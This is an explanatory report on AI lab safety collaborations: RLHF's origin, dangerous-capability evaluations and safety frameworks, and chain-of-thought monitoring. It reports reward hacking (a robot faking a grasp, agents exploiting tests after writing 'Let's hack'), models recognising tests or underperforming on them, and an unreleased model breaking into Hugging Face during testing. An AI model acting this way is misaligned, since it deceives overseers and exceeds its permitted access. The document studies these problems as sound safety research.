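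3. The reward model learns from all the choices so far, and the agent then trains on the updated model.

Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. The model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is about 0.73. Training minimises a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person prefers the first clip and 1.31 if they prefer the second, so a surprising choice changes the model more.

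People sometimes press the wrong button, so the researchers also assumed that 10% of answers were random. This lowers the probability in the example to about 0.71. They trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. But on some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

The reward model makes the method feasible. An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person could watch. People judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and the model scored the rest.

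### What the experiment found

The researchers first used tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. They then taught it behaviours that had no score.

| Task | Who compared the clips | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | Contractors; an author on two tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true score |
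| Seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 per game | Mixed, from better than standard training to failure |
| Robot backflip | Authors | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Robot moving on one leg | Authors | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Driving level with other cars | Authors | About 1,300 | Worked for much of the time |

The contractors needed between 30 minutes and five hours per task. For the backflip, the agent practised for about 70 simulated hours while a person spent less than one hour judging clips.

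In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than standard training. An untrained agent rarely overtakes a car by accident, so the game's score gives it little to learn from, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) acknowledged in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, including Qbert and Breakout.

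The results from human feedback were less certain than the others because Christiano and colleagues ran each of the main tests with it only once. They averaged three or five runs for computer-generated feedback and standard training. DeepMind's announcement describes the backflip as something a non-expert could teach, but the researchers had judged those clips themselves.

The experiment also produced examples of reward hacking, a problem discussed in the 2016 paper. When the researchers collected all the feedback at the start of training, an agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies were very long. In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers added lines to the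 image to help people judge depth.

### Who did what

Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg worked at DeepMind, and Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI. The sixth author, Tom Brown, listed Google Brain as his employer, but according to a footnote he did the work at OpenAI. Each lab therefore had three authors on the paper, which matches the split in DeepMind's announcement.

Neither announcement specifies who designed the method, wrote the code or paid the contractors. Christiano's name comes first and Amodei's last, positions that in this field often go to the main contributor and the senior researcher. This order suggests OpenAI led the project, but it doesn't show which lab learned more.

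Much of the knowledge behind the experiment was already public. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm took the same basic approach as papers published in 2012 and 2014 by a group outside both labs. Their own contribution was to make it work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks. They used Google's TensorFlow software and OpenAI's Gym, and trained the Atari agents with an algorithm that DeepMind had published, all of which OpenAI could get without a joint project.

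Researchers on a joint project could still pass on practical skills to each other. Amodei told Wiblin that machine learning involves "lots of hidden knowledge", which researchers tell each other but find hard to put into papers. Getting the reward model to work required many small decisions, such as how to scale rewards and how long to make the clips. The paper describes some of these, but the people who made them together probably learned more than its readers did.

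The 2017 paper is also much stronger evidence of commitment than the 2016 one. In 2016 OpenAI contributed one listed author and part of Christiano's time to writing a paper. In July 2017 Amodei described OpenAI's safety team as himself and Christiano, with a third person about to join, so the whole team had worked on the experiment with DeepMind. Staff from both labs had to agree on a design and endorse the same results, including the failures.

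Amodei told Wiblin that one motive for the collaboration was to get the organisations to work together. The researchers may have run the experiment jointly for the sake of good relations, even if one lab could have done it alone.

### From games to language models

The collaboration continued for at least another year. In 2018 Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, again from DeepMind and OpenAI, combined comparisons with human demonstrations in Atari games. That year Leike, Legg and others at DeepMind also published a research agenda based on reward models. The agenda is a clear sign that the joint work influenced DeepMind's own research, though Leike and Legg might have pursued the subject anyway.

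OpenAI applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019). People compared pieces of text instead of video clips, a reward model learned from their choices, and the language model took the place of the game-playing agent. Ziegler and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model from drifting too far from its original writing. All three OpenAI researchers who worked on the 2017 paper also worked on this one.

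This approach became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used a similar procedure for ChatGPT later that year. At DeepMind, Glaese and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot called Sparrow using human preferences and judgements about whether it had broken specific rules.

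RLHF proved to have great commercial value. In the conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, a speaker who seems to be Amodei called it "the whole reason" for building larger language models at OpenAI, because smaller ones were not capable enough to benefit from it. He was speaking years later, at a company that presents safety and scaling as closely linked, so he may have overstated RLHF's role.

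The joint paper is a better explanation for the first step in this history than for the later ones. At OpenAI the same people carried the method from games to text, but Christiano and Amodei already worked there and might have developed it without DeepMind. DeepMind's Sparrow came five years after the joint experiment and six months after Ouyang and colleagues published their results, so DeepMind could have learned from those results as well. By then Leike had moved to OpenAI, where he worked with Ouyang on the 2022 paper.

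Meta took no part in the 2017 experiment but also adopted RLHF, using it to train the chat versions of its Llama 2 models (Touvron et al., 2023). Working together may have given OpenAI and DeepMind a head start, but another company could adopt the method by reading the published papers and hiring people able to apply it.

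## The 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks, and what the labs did next

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023), the next major cross-lab paper after the 2017 experiment, argued for dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. Within a year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework, a policy that links the results of such tests to decisions on training, security and release.

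This apparent spillover to three companies, which by then sold competing chatbots, may have had sources other than the joint paper. OpenAI and Anthropic had already let the same outside group test their models, governments were asking for similar tests, and each lab could read the policies that the others published.

### Who signed and what they shared

Google DeepMind led the paper and employed both its first author, Toby Shevlane, and its last, Allan Dafoe. None of the three authors from OpenAI and Anthropic came from the teams that train models. OpenAI's Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance, and Anthropic's Jack Clark was a co-founder who ran its policy work.

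The paper has no statement of who did what, though one footnote names Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind as the leader of a project on manipulation. In the acknowledgements, Shevlane and colleagues thank the participants in two events in February 2023, an online discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations. Leung organised the workshop with Anne le Roux and Steven Adler, who also worked at OpenAI. They also thank Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Beth Barnes, the head of ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous abilities. People who build such tests could have exchanged practical advice at the workshop, which would make it a more likely source of spillovers than the paper itself.

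Many of the authors already knew each other. Eight of the 21 had co-written at least one of two earlier reports, on malicious uses of AI (2018) and on ways to check developers' claims (2020).

The labs wrote this position paper together but ran no new experiment for it. It briefly describes tests that were already under way. ARC Evals had examined whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could spread on their own, and Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model tries to make an unsuspecting person say a particular word.

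### From a test result to a decision

Shevlane and colleagues defined extreme risks by their scale, for example tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They proposed dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and alignment evaluations, which measure whether it is inclined to do harm, for example by resisting attempts to shut it down. A model can have the capability without the inclination if, for instance, it is able to break into computer systems but never does so without permission.

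"Model evaluation for extreme risks" predicted that alignment would be harder to test than dangerous capabilities. A model may behave well in a test but badly when it has a real opportunity to gain influence, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends. The paper therefore advised developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if it would be capable of extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it had harmful goals.

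The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities:

- Cyber-offence: finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems while avoiding detection.
- Deception: making people believe false statements and keeping track of what to hide from them.
- Persuasion and manipulation: changing people's beliefs, or getting them to do things they otherwise would not.
- Political strategy: planning how to gain and use political influence.
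- Weapons acquisition: getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones.
- Long-horizon planning: making plans with many steps and adapting them when something goes wrong.
- AI development: building new AI systems, or greatly speeding up the people who do.
- Situational awareness: knowing that it is a model, and whether it is in training, in a test or in use.
- Self-proliferation: escaping from its developer's computers, earning money and running copies of itself elsewhere.

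The authors then described how test results should affect a developer's decisions:

1. Before a large training run, the developer tests weaker models and forecasts what the new one will be able to do.
2. During training, the developer repeats the tests at regular intervals. After a worrying result, it can look for the cause, change the training method, train a smaller model or pause.
3. Before release, the developer's own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors test the model. The developer decides whether to release it and with what restrictions, and then widens access gradually.
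4. After release, the developer watches for unexpected behaviour and tests the model again after any update that could increase the risk.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" also calls for stronger security for models with dangerous abilities, including isolation from other systems and close monitoring. It adds that developers might need to test a model even before their own staff use it, for example as a coding assistant.

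They also saw reasons for rivals to withhold information. Test results can reveal that a competitor is about to release a better product, which may tempt others to rush. People could use test questions about weapons to train a dangerous model, and methods for bringing out a model's hidden abilities could help criminals. The paper's example of a safer arrangement was for developers to tell each other promptly about unexpected alignment problems but describe their training only in outline. They would report dangerous capabilities only above high thresholds, and wait until release to say more. A rival building its own tests would need the kind of detail that this advice restricts. Readers could learn much more from the paper about organising decisions around tests than about running them.

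### A timeline of tests and frameworks

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | OpenAI staff help organise a workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and reports outside testing; ARC Evals describes its tests of GPT-4 and Claude |
| May 2023 | Researchers from all three labs publish *Model evaluation for extreme risks* |
| July 2023 | Seven American companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promise the White House to test models before release |
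| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals publishes a general description of such policies |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first Preparedness Framework |
| March 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes dangerous-capability tests of its Gemini models |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its first Frontier Safety Framework |
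| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise, at a summit in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic revises its policy |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI revises its framework |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind publishes the third version of its framework |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy and drops its unconditional commitment to pause |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces another rewrite |

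Anthropic, with one author on the paper, published a framework four months later. OpenAI, with two authors, took seven months, and Google DeepMind, with ten, took almost a year. If the number of authors had determined how fast a lab acted, the order would have been reversed. A large company may need longer to approve a policy, so the order is only weak evidence against the paper's influence.

### Which capabilities entered the frameworks

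The three labs' first frameworks differed. Anthropic defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that had two authors on the 2023 paper). Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels" in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

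OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required staff to score each model's risk from low to critical in four categories, before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower. In cybersecurity, for example, a model scored high if, without human help, it could find valuable flaws in well-defended systems and show how to exploit them.

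The table compares the paper's nine capabilities with each lab's first framework and a recent one: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's version of September 2025. "Yes" means the lab gave the capability its own category or threshold. "Research" means OpenAI studies the capability without setting a threshold for release. Some matches are judgement calls because the labs divide the capabilities differently.

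| Capability in the 2023 paper | Anthropic, 2023 → 2026 | OpenAI, 2023 → 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2024 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | No → no | Yes → yes | Yes → yes |
| Deception | No → part of misalignment | Part of persuasion → research | No → part of misalignment |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No → no | Yes → no | No → yes |
| Political strategy | No → no | No → no | No → no |
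| Weapons acquisition | Yes → yes | Yes → yes | Yes → yes |
| Long-horizon planning | No → part of misalignment | Part of autonomy → research | No → no |
| AI development | No → yes | Part of autonomy → yes | Yes → yes |
| Situational awareness | No → no | No → research, as deliberate underperformance on tests | No → part of misalignment |
| Self-proliferation | Yes → no | Part of autonomy → research | Yes → no |

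The first frameworks from all three labs covered weapons and self-proliferation, and two had a category for cyber-offence. Testers had already examined GPT-4 for versions of these three risks before the paper came out. ARC Evals tested for self-proliferation, while OpenAI and its outside testers looked at cybersecurity and at whether the model could buy certain chemicals.

Political strategy and situational awareness are more useful for tracing the paper's influence because they were less obvious choices. No lab gave either its own category at first, and political strategy is still missing from all three frameworks. The labs converged on a few capabilities that were already being tested and did not adopt the paper's whole list.

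### What else could explain the similarities

OpenAI's earlier work explains its choice of categories. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 had sections on weapons, cybersecurity, influence operations and risky behaviour such as acquiring resources. These match the four categories of its December framework: weapons, cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy. Anthropic had also begun studying such risks before the paper appeared. In July 2023 it described about six months of work with biosecurity experts to find out what its models could contribute to a biological attack.

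Anthropic and OpenAI probably followed ARC Evals in how they described self-proliferation. Shevlane and colleagues used the term "self-proliferation", as did Google DeepMind in its 2024 tests, but Anthropic and OpenAI wrote about autonomous replication and adaptation, as ARC Evals did. In 2023, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for originating the kind of policy that had inspired its own. When OpenAI credited other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies, it linked to the September post by ARC Evals. The paper's influence is hard to separate from that of ARC Evals because Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, co-wrote the paper.

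Other details suggest that labs copied from published policies. In its first policy, Anthropic compared the help a model could give an attacker with what people could find using search engines or textbooks. Three months later, OpenAI gave the same two examples in the opposite order. Anthropic also promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind set the intervals at a sixfold increase and three months. The 2023 paper recommended only "regular intervals", so Google DeepMind probably took this scheme from Anthropic's policy or from someone who knew it.

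OpenAI's 2025 framework goes further and credits its rivals. In one footnote, OpenAI says that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy, introduced six months earlier. In another, it says that a framework from Meta, which had no author on the 2023 paper, partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. These footnotes are the clearest evidence of a spillover between the labs in this case, because they show that OpenAI used ideas from public documents that competitors had developed at their own expense.

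Companies may also copy safety practices to attract staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Amodei runs Anthropic, and his account supports the company's strategy, so it needs independent confirmation. If he is right, a rival could adopt the visible part of a policy without learning how to carry it out.

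Government pressure partly explains when the labs published their frameworks and why other companies did the same. The promises companies made to the White House in July 2023 already covered biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. OpenAI's first framework referred to those promises. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, where companies agreed to publish theirs before the Paris summit in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, none of which had an author on the paper, published frameworks that month. At the same time, OpenAI (2025) reported on its commitments and said it was revising its framework.

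But governments also learned from the companies. GovAI traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act partly to company frameworks. Government pressure therefore better explains why more companies published frameworks after 2024 than why Anthropic designed its first one as it did.

The effect of job moves is harder to assess. Clark, Christiano and Barnes had all worked at OpenAI before the paper, and could have taken a shared way of thinking about risk to Anthropic and ARC Evals. Nothing in the frameworks' wording or thresholds distinguishes that influence from the ordinary exchange of ideas among people who kept in touch.

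The paper had its clearest influence on Google DeepMind. Phuong, Shevlane, Dafoe and at least two other authors worked on the lab's 2024 tests, which covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and self-reasoning, which is closely related to situational awareness. The lab was carrying out its own research agenda, so this does not count as a spillover from a rival.

One figure in the paper may have influenced the other two labs. Anthropic's first policy, like the paper, gave hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of catastrophe, and OpenAI used the same figure in December. For deaths, however, Anthropic wrote "thousands" where the paper had tens of thousands, and OpenAI's 2025 definition also uses thousands. OpenAI could have taken the figures from Anthropic. A shared round number is also weak evidence of influence, because people who attended the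 same meetings could have heard it there.

Anthropic's first year under its policy also shows that signing a paper does not guarantee that a lab will follow it. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that a model can have abilities nobody has noticed. Their example was GPT-3, whose performance improved greatly once researchers asked it to write out its reasoning, many months after its release. An Anthropic co-founder had signed this warning, but the lab did not apply it consistently for more than a year. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports finding in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to write out its reasoning. Anthropic judged the risk to be low and began to track such gaps.

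The paper was probably one statement of ideas already circulating among the labs, ARC Evals and a small group of governance researchers. It may have made those ideas more respectable and sped up their adoption. The frameworks' specific shared features more plausibly come from earlier tests, ARC Evals and the labs' published policies.

### Where the frameworks now differ

If the labs still worked from a common template, their frameworks should have changed in similar ways, and on self-proliferation they did. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that the abilities it had worried about did not require its next level of safeguards, and it replaced the threshold with a checkpoint that leads to more testing. OpenAI moved the subject to its research list in April 2025. By September 2025, Google DeepMind no longer had a separate level for it either.

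OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category from its voluntary framework in 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation as a category the same year. Californian and European rules still require OpenAI to address the subject, and the separate *Frontier Governance Framework* it wrote to meet them covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The labs all track AI development, but their thresholds differ. AI progress crosses a threshold in Anthropic's 2026 policy if it reaches, or is expected to reach, twice its previous fastest sustained rate, plausibly because AI is automating research. For example, if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for a factor of 81. OpenAI's critical threshold requires either an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist,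 or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. A lasting threefold acceleration would cross Anthropic's threshold but might not cross OpenAI's.

The largest difference concerns what happens after a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt further development of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic gave up its own unconditional promise in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

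- If Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay as needed until its own are at least as good.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

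The third commitment is close to a written promise to use a rival's safety knowledge. The promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence of what the competitor has done, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack information about its rivals. The commitment will therefore have little effect if labs keep their best safeguards secret. The first two commitments have the same weakness, because a company that waits for proof of its rivals' caution may never receive any. If every lab made only conditional promises, perhaps none would act first.

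OpenAI's framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI adopted this provision ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, so Anthropic could have followed its example, but the two companies could also have responded separately to the same competition.

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its rules after one of its unreleased models, during testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early evidence also suggested that another model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused training for about two weeks and put its largest run on hold. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that raised computing costs by about 20% for the models it covered. The model that broke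 into Hugging Face had not been monitored this way because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Two OpenAI employees had signed the 2023 paper, which advised isolating and monitoring risky models, but the breach explains the new monitoring much better than the paper does.

OpenAI concluded in September that Astra did meet the critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

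Anthropic's new policy leaves it free to pause in cases that its three commitments do not cover. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher 2026) reports that in November the company delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to develop better safeguards. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco 2026). A few hours after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

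Both companies also proposed that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before going beyond set capability levels. OpenAI probably did not decide on a delay within hours of reading about Anthropic's. The two may have talked beforehand, or each may have reacted separately to the same dangers and political pressure. In either case, two rivals made nearly the same safety decision at almost the same time without a joint paper.

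## The 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning

In July 2025, two years after the paper on testing for extreme risks, 41 researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A monitor is a program, usually another model, that reads this reasoning and flags signs of harmful behaviour. The authors asked developers to measure how well monitoring works, publish the results and use them in decisions. These requests are specific enough to compare with what each lab had done by December 2026.

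### Who signed

The first authors were Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research. The senior authors were Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic. The labs may have found it easier to join a paper led by outsiders than one led by a competitor.

OpenAI's signatories in 2023 had worked on governance. In 2025 they included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and a co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, who had commented on a draft of the 2016 paper, also signed. People this senior can change how a company trains its models, so if OpenAI ignored the paper, it was not because its signatories lacked influence.

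The four endorsers, listed separately from the authors, were Geoffrey Hinton, Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, and two former OpenAI researchers at newer companies, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever. Their names made the paper more persuasive but did not add to what the labs shared. According to a note on the first page, the paper gives the views of its authors and not necessarily those of their employers, so no lab promised anything.

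The paper reports no new experiment, but each lab had recently published its own. Korbak and colleagues cite a March 2025 OpenAI study of monitoring for misbehaviour, which five of OpenAI's six signatories had co-written. Four of Anthropic's five signatories had worked on a study from that spring, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Eight days before the joint paper, three of Google DeepMind's eleven signatories had published a co-written paper on when models struggle to evade monitors. According to Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), its safety team had made experiments on monitoring a priority "a couple of years ago", or about a year before the joint paper.

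### Why written reasoning can be informative

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that process information in a fixed number of layers and write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Information from a late layer can get back to an earlier one only through the tokens the model writes. A model can therefore do only a limited number of steps in a row without writing something down. Similarly, most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

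Korbak and colleagues concluded that on hard enough tasks, a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory. People can usually read it because models learn from human writing. The most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require long planning, so some of the plan should appear in the chain of thought. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning without needing to, but this habit is less reliable.

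The usual way of training reasoning models also helps monitoring. Developers reward the final answer and do not grade the reasoning, so training puts little pressure on the reasoning to look good. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Researchers have also used the written reasoning to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested.

The authors called this opportunity fragile for several reasons. With much more reinforcement learning, reasoning may drift away from readable English, since only the answer has to be right. If developers also grade the reasoning, perhaps rewarding short or inoffensive text, it may become a less accurate record of how the model decides. Grading only the answers can have a weaker form of this effect, because the same network produces both the answers and the reasoning. New architectures might let models reason at length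 without writing any text.

Critics of chain-of-thought monitoring had already shown that models' written reasoning is often incomplete. The authors agreed, but argued that a monitor can be useful without seeing everything. They also warned that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence that a model is safe, and recommended monitoring only in addition to other safety research. They doubted that labs should promise to preserve the ability to monitor reasoning unconditionally, because some ways of training a model's reasoning might make the model safer.

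### Three requests to developers

1. Build measures. Developers and other researchers should try out tests of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can do its job on a given model, and agree on standard ones.
2. Publish results. Once credible tests exist, developers should run them periodically and report the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the documents that labs publish about new models. They may stop if the tests turn out to have no safety value for them.
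3. Use the results in decisions. Developers should consider monitorability when they decide whether to train or release a model. If it falls during training, for example, they might go back to an earlier version of the model.

Meeting the first two requests takes staff time and may embarrass a lab. Meeting the third could mean giving up a better product, but the authors ask a lab only to consider the results. They set no minimum score, and in one of their examples a lab accepts slightly worse monitorability in return for a much better-behaved model.

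### The measures each lab built

Google DeepMind responded most directly to the first request. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, October 2025) cites the joint paper's call for standard tests and proposes two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the user can follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether the text contains every step the user would need to reach the same answer. A complete argument in a language the user can't read would score 0 for legibility but could score 4 for coverage.

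A language model assigns both scores, following a prompt that the researchers published for others to use. It scores only correct answers to hard questions, because on easy questions the written reasoning may have little to do with how the tested model found the answer, and a wrong answer may mean only that the tested model was confused. To check the scores, the researchers garbled good chains of thought or removed steps from them, and the scores fell as expected.

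All five models they tested averaged between 95% and almost 100% of the maximum score. The models included OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B but none from Anthropic, since the method requires access to the full reasoning. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to rank models, although a sharp fall would still be a useful warning. The joint paper had suggested having one model judge the clarity of another's reasoning. Scott Emmons and Shah worked on both papers, so the suggestion may have originated at Google DeepMind.

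OpenAI built a larger set of tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published in December, describes 13 tests of three types:

- Intervention: researchers change something in the model's task, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- Process: the model solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took.
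- Outcome: the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

OpenAI's score, g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest answers scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing.

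Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not seem to make them much harder to monitor. OpenAI also found that a small model reasoning for longer can nearly match a large one and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power, which OpenAI called a "monitorability tax".

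In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (April 2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of OpenAI's test data and some code, partly so that other developers could report results too. They also fixed a statistical problem. OpenAI runs each intervention problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. It had kept every problem where the behaviour was more common with the change, but chance alone produces such a difference in about half of the problems where the change has no effect. As a result, monitorability had wrongly appeared to fall late in a training run on one test. The new method uses 60% of the runs to select problems and the rest to score them. Labs that select and score problems differently could get different scores for equally monitorable models, so a common measure requires shared code as well as shared definitions.

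By November, OpenAI's researchers were less optimistic. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control what it writes in that reasoning, both as indirect signs of trouble. The first ability increased as models got better at predicting text, the goal of basic training, and with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. They concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Korbak, by then a former OpenAI employee, and Pachocki were among the authors.

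Anthropic relied more on tests that already existed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) says that Anthropic's system cards report results from SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks for studying sabotage and monitoring. SHADE-Arena came out in June 2025, a month before the joint paper, and Joe Benton of Anthropic and Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research co-wrote both papers. The joint paper can't have led to SHADE-Arena's creation, but it may have encouraged Anthropic to keep reporting the results.

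### What the labs published

In March 2026, with GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI became the first lab to report in a standard system card how much reading a model's reasoning improves monitoring. It later added monitorability results to the cards of three older models. Guan and colleagues promised that OpenAI would keep reporting such results as long as this kind of monitoring remained important to its safety strategy.

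Davies and Bearman compared what the three labs had disclosed by mid-October 2026. The table summarises their findings.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | Own measures | Own measures | Its 0–4 legibility score |
| Reasoning that matches how the model decides | Own tests | Own tests, including a score for unfaithful reasoning | No regular results in its safety reports |
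| Bad behaviour that monitors catch | Own tests | SHADE-Arena, LinuxArena and others | LinuxArena, a version based on its own code, and others |
| Gain from reading the reasoning | Monitors see actions, reasoning or everything | Monitors with and without the reasoning, on SHADE-Arena | Monitors see actions, reasoning or both |
| Model's control over its reasoning text | Much higher than in two earlier models | Slightly higher than in an earlier model | No higher than in an earlier model, at equal length |

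Davies and Bearman judged that all three labs fully disclosed the gain from reading the reasoning, but only partly disclosed the other four indicators they audited. They found no standard benchmark. Even where two labs report on the same subject, their tasks and methods differ, which makes the numbers hard to compare. Outsiders also have trouble repeating the tests because they mostly rely on private set-ups.

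Publishing monitorability results invited more criticism once the results got worse. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol for most output lengths, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The disclosure drew critical press coverage and questions from a US senator. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. In October, Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its predecessors, though it still found the model's reasoning legible and informative. A lab that only wanted credit for signing a paper would have had little reason to publish such results.

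Regulation is another possible explanation. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice has labs report to the European AI Office what the joint paper requested. Labs that have to test monitorability for a regulator can publish the results with little extra work. But a report to a regulator need not be public, so the code explains the testing better than it explains the publication.

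### Decisions on training and release

The third request has had the least visible effect. OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, in line with the joint paper's warning and OpenAI's own March 2025 study. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, kept the policy and began improving its internal checks.

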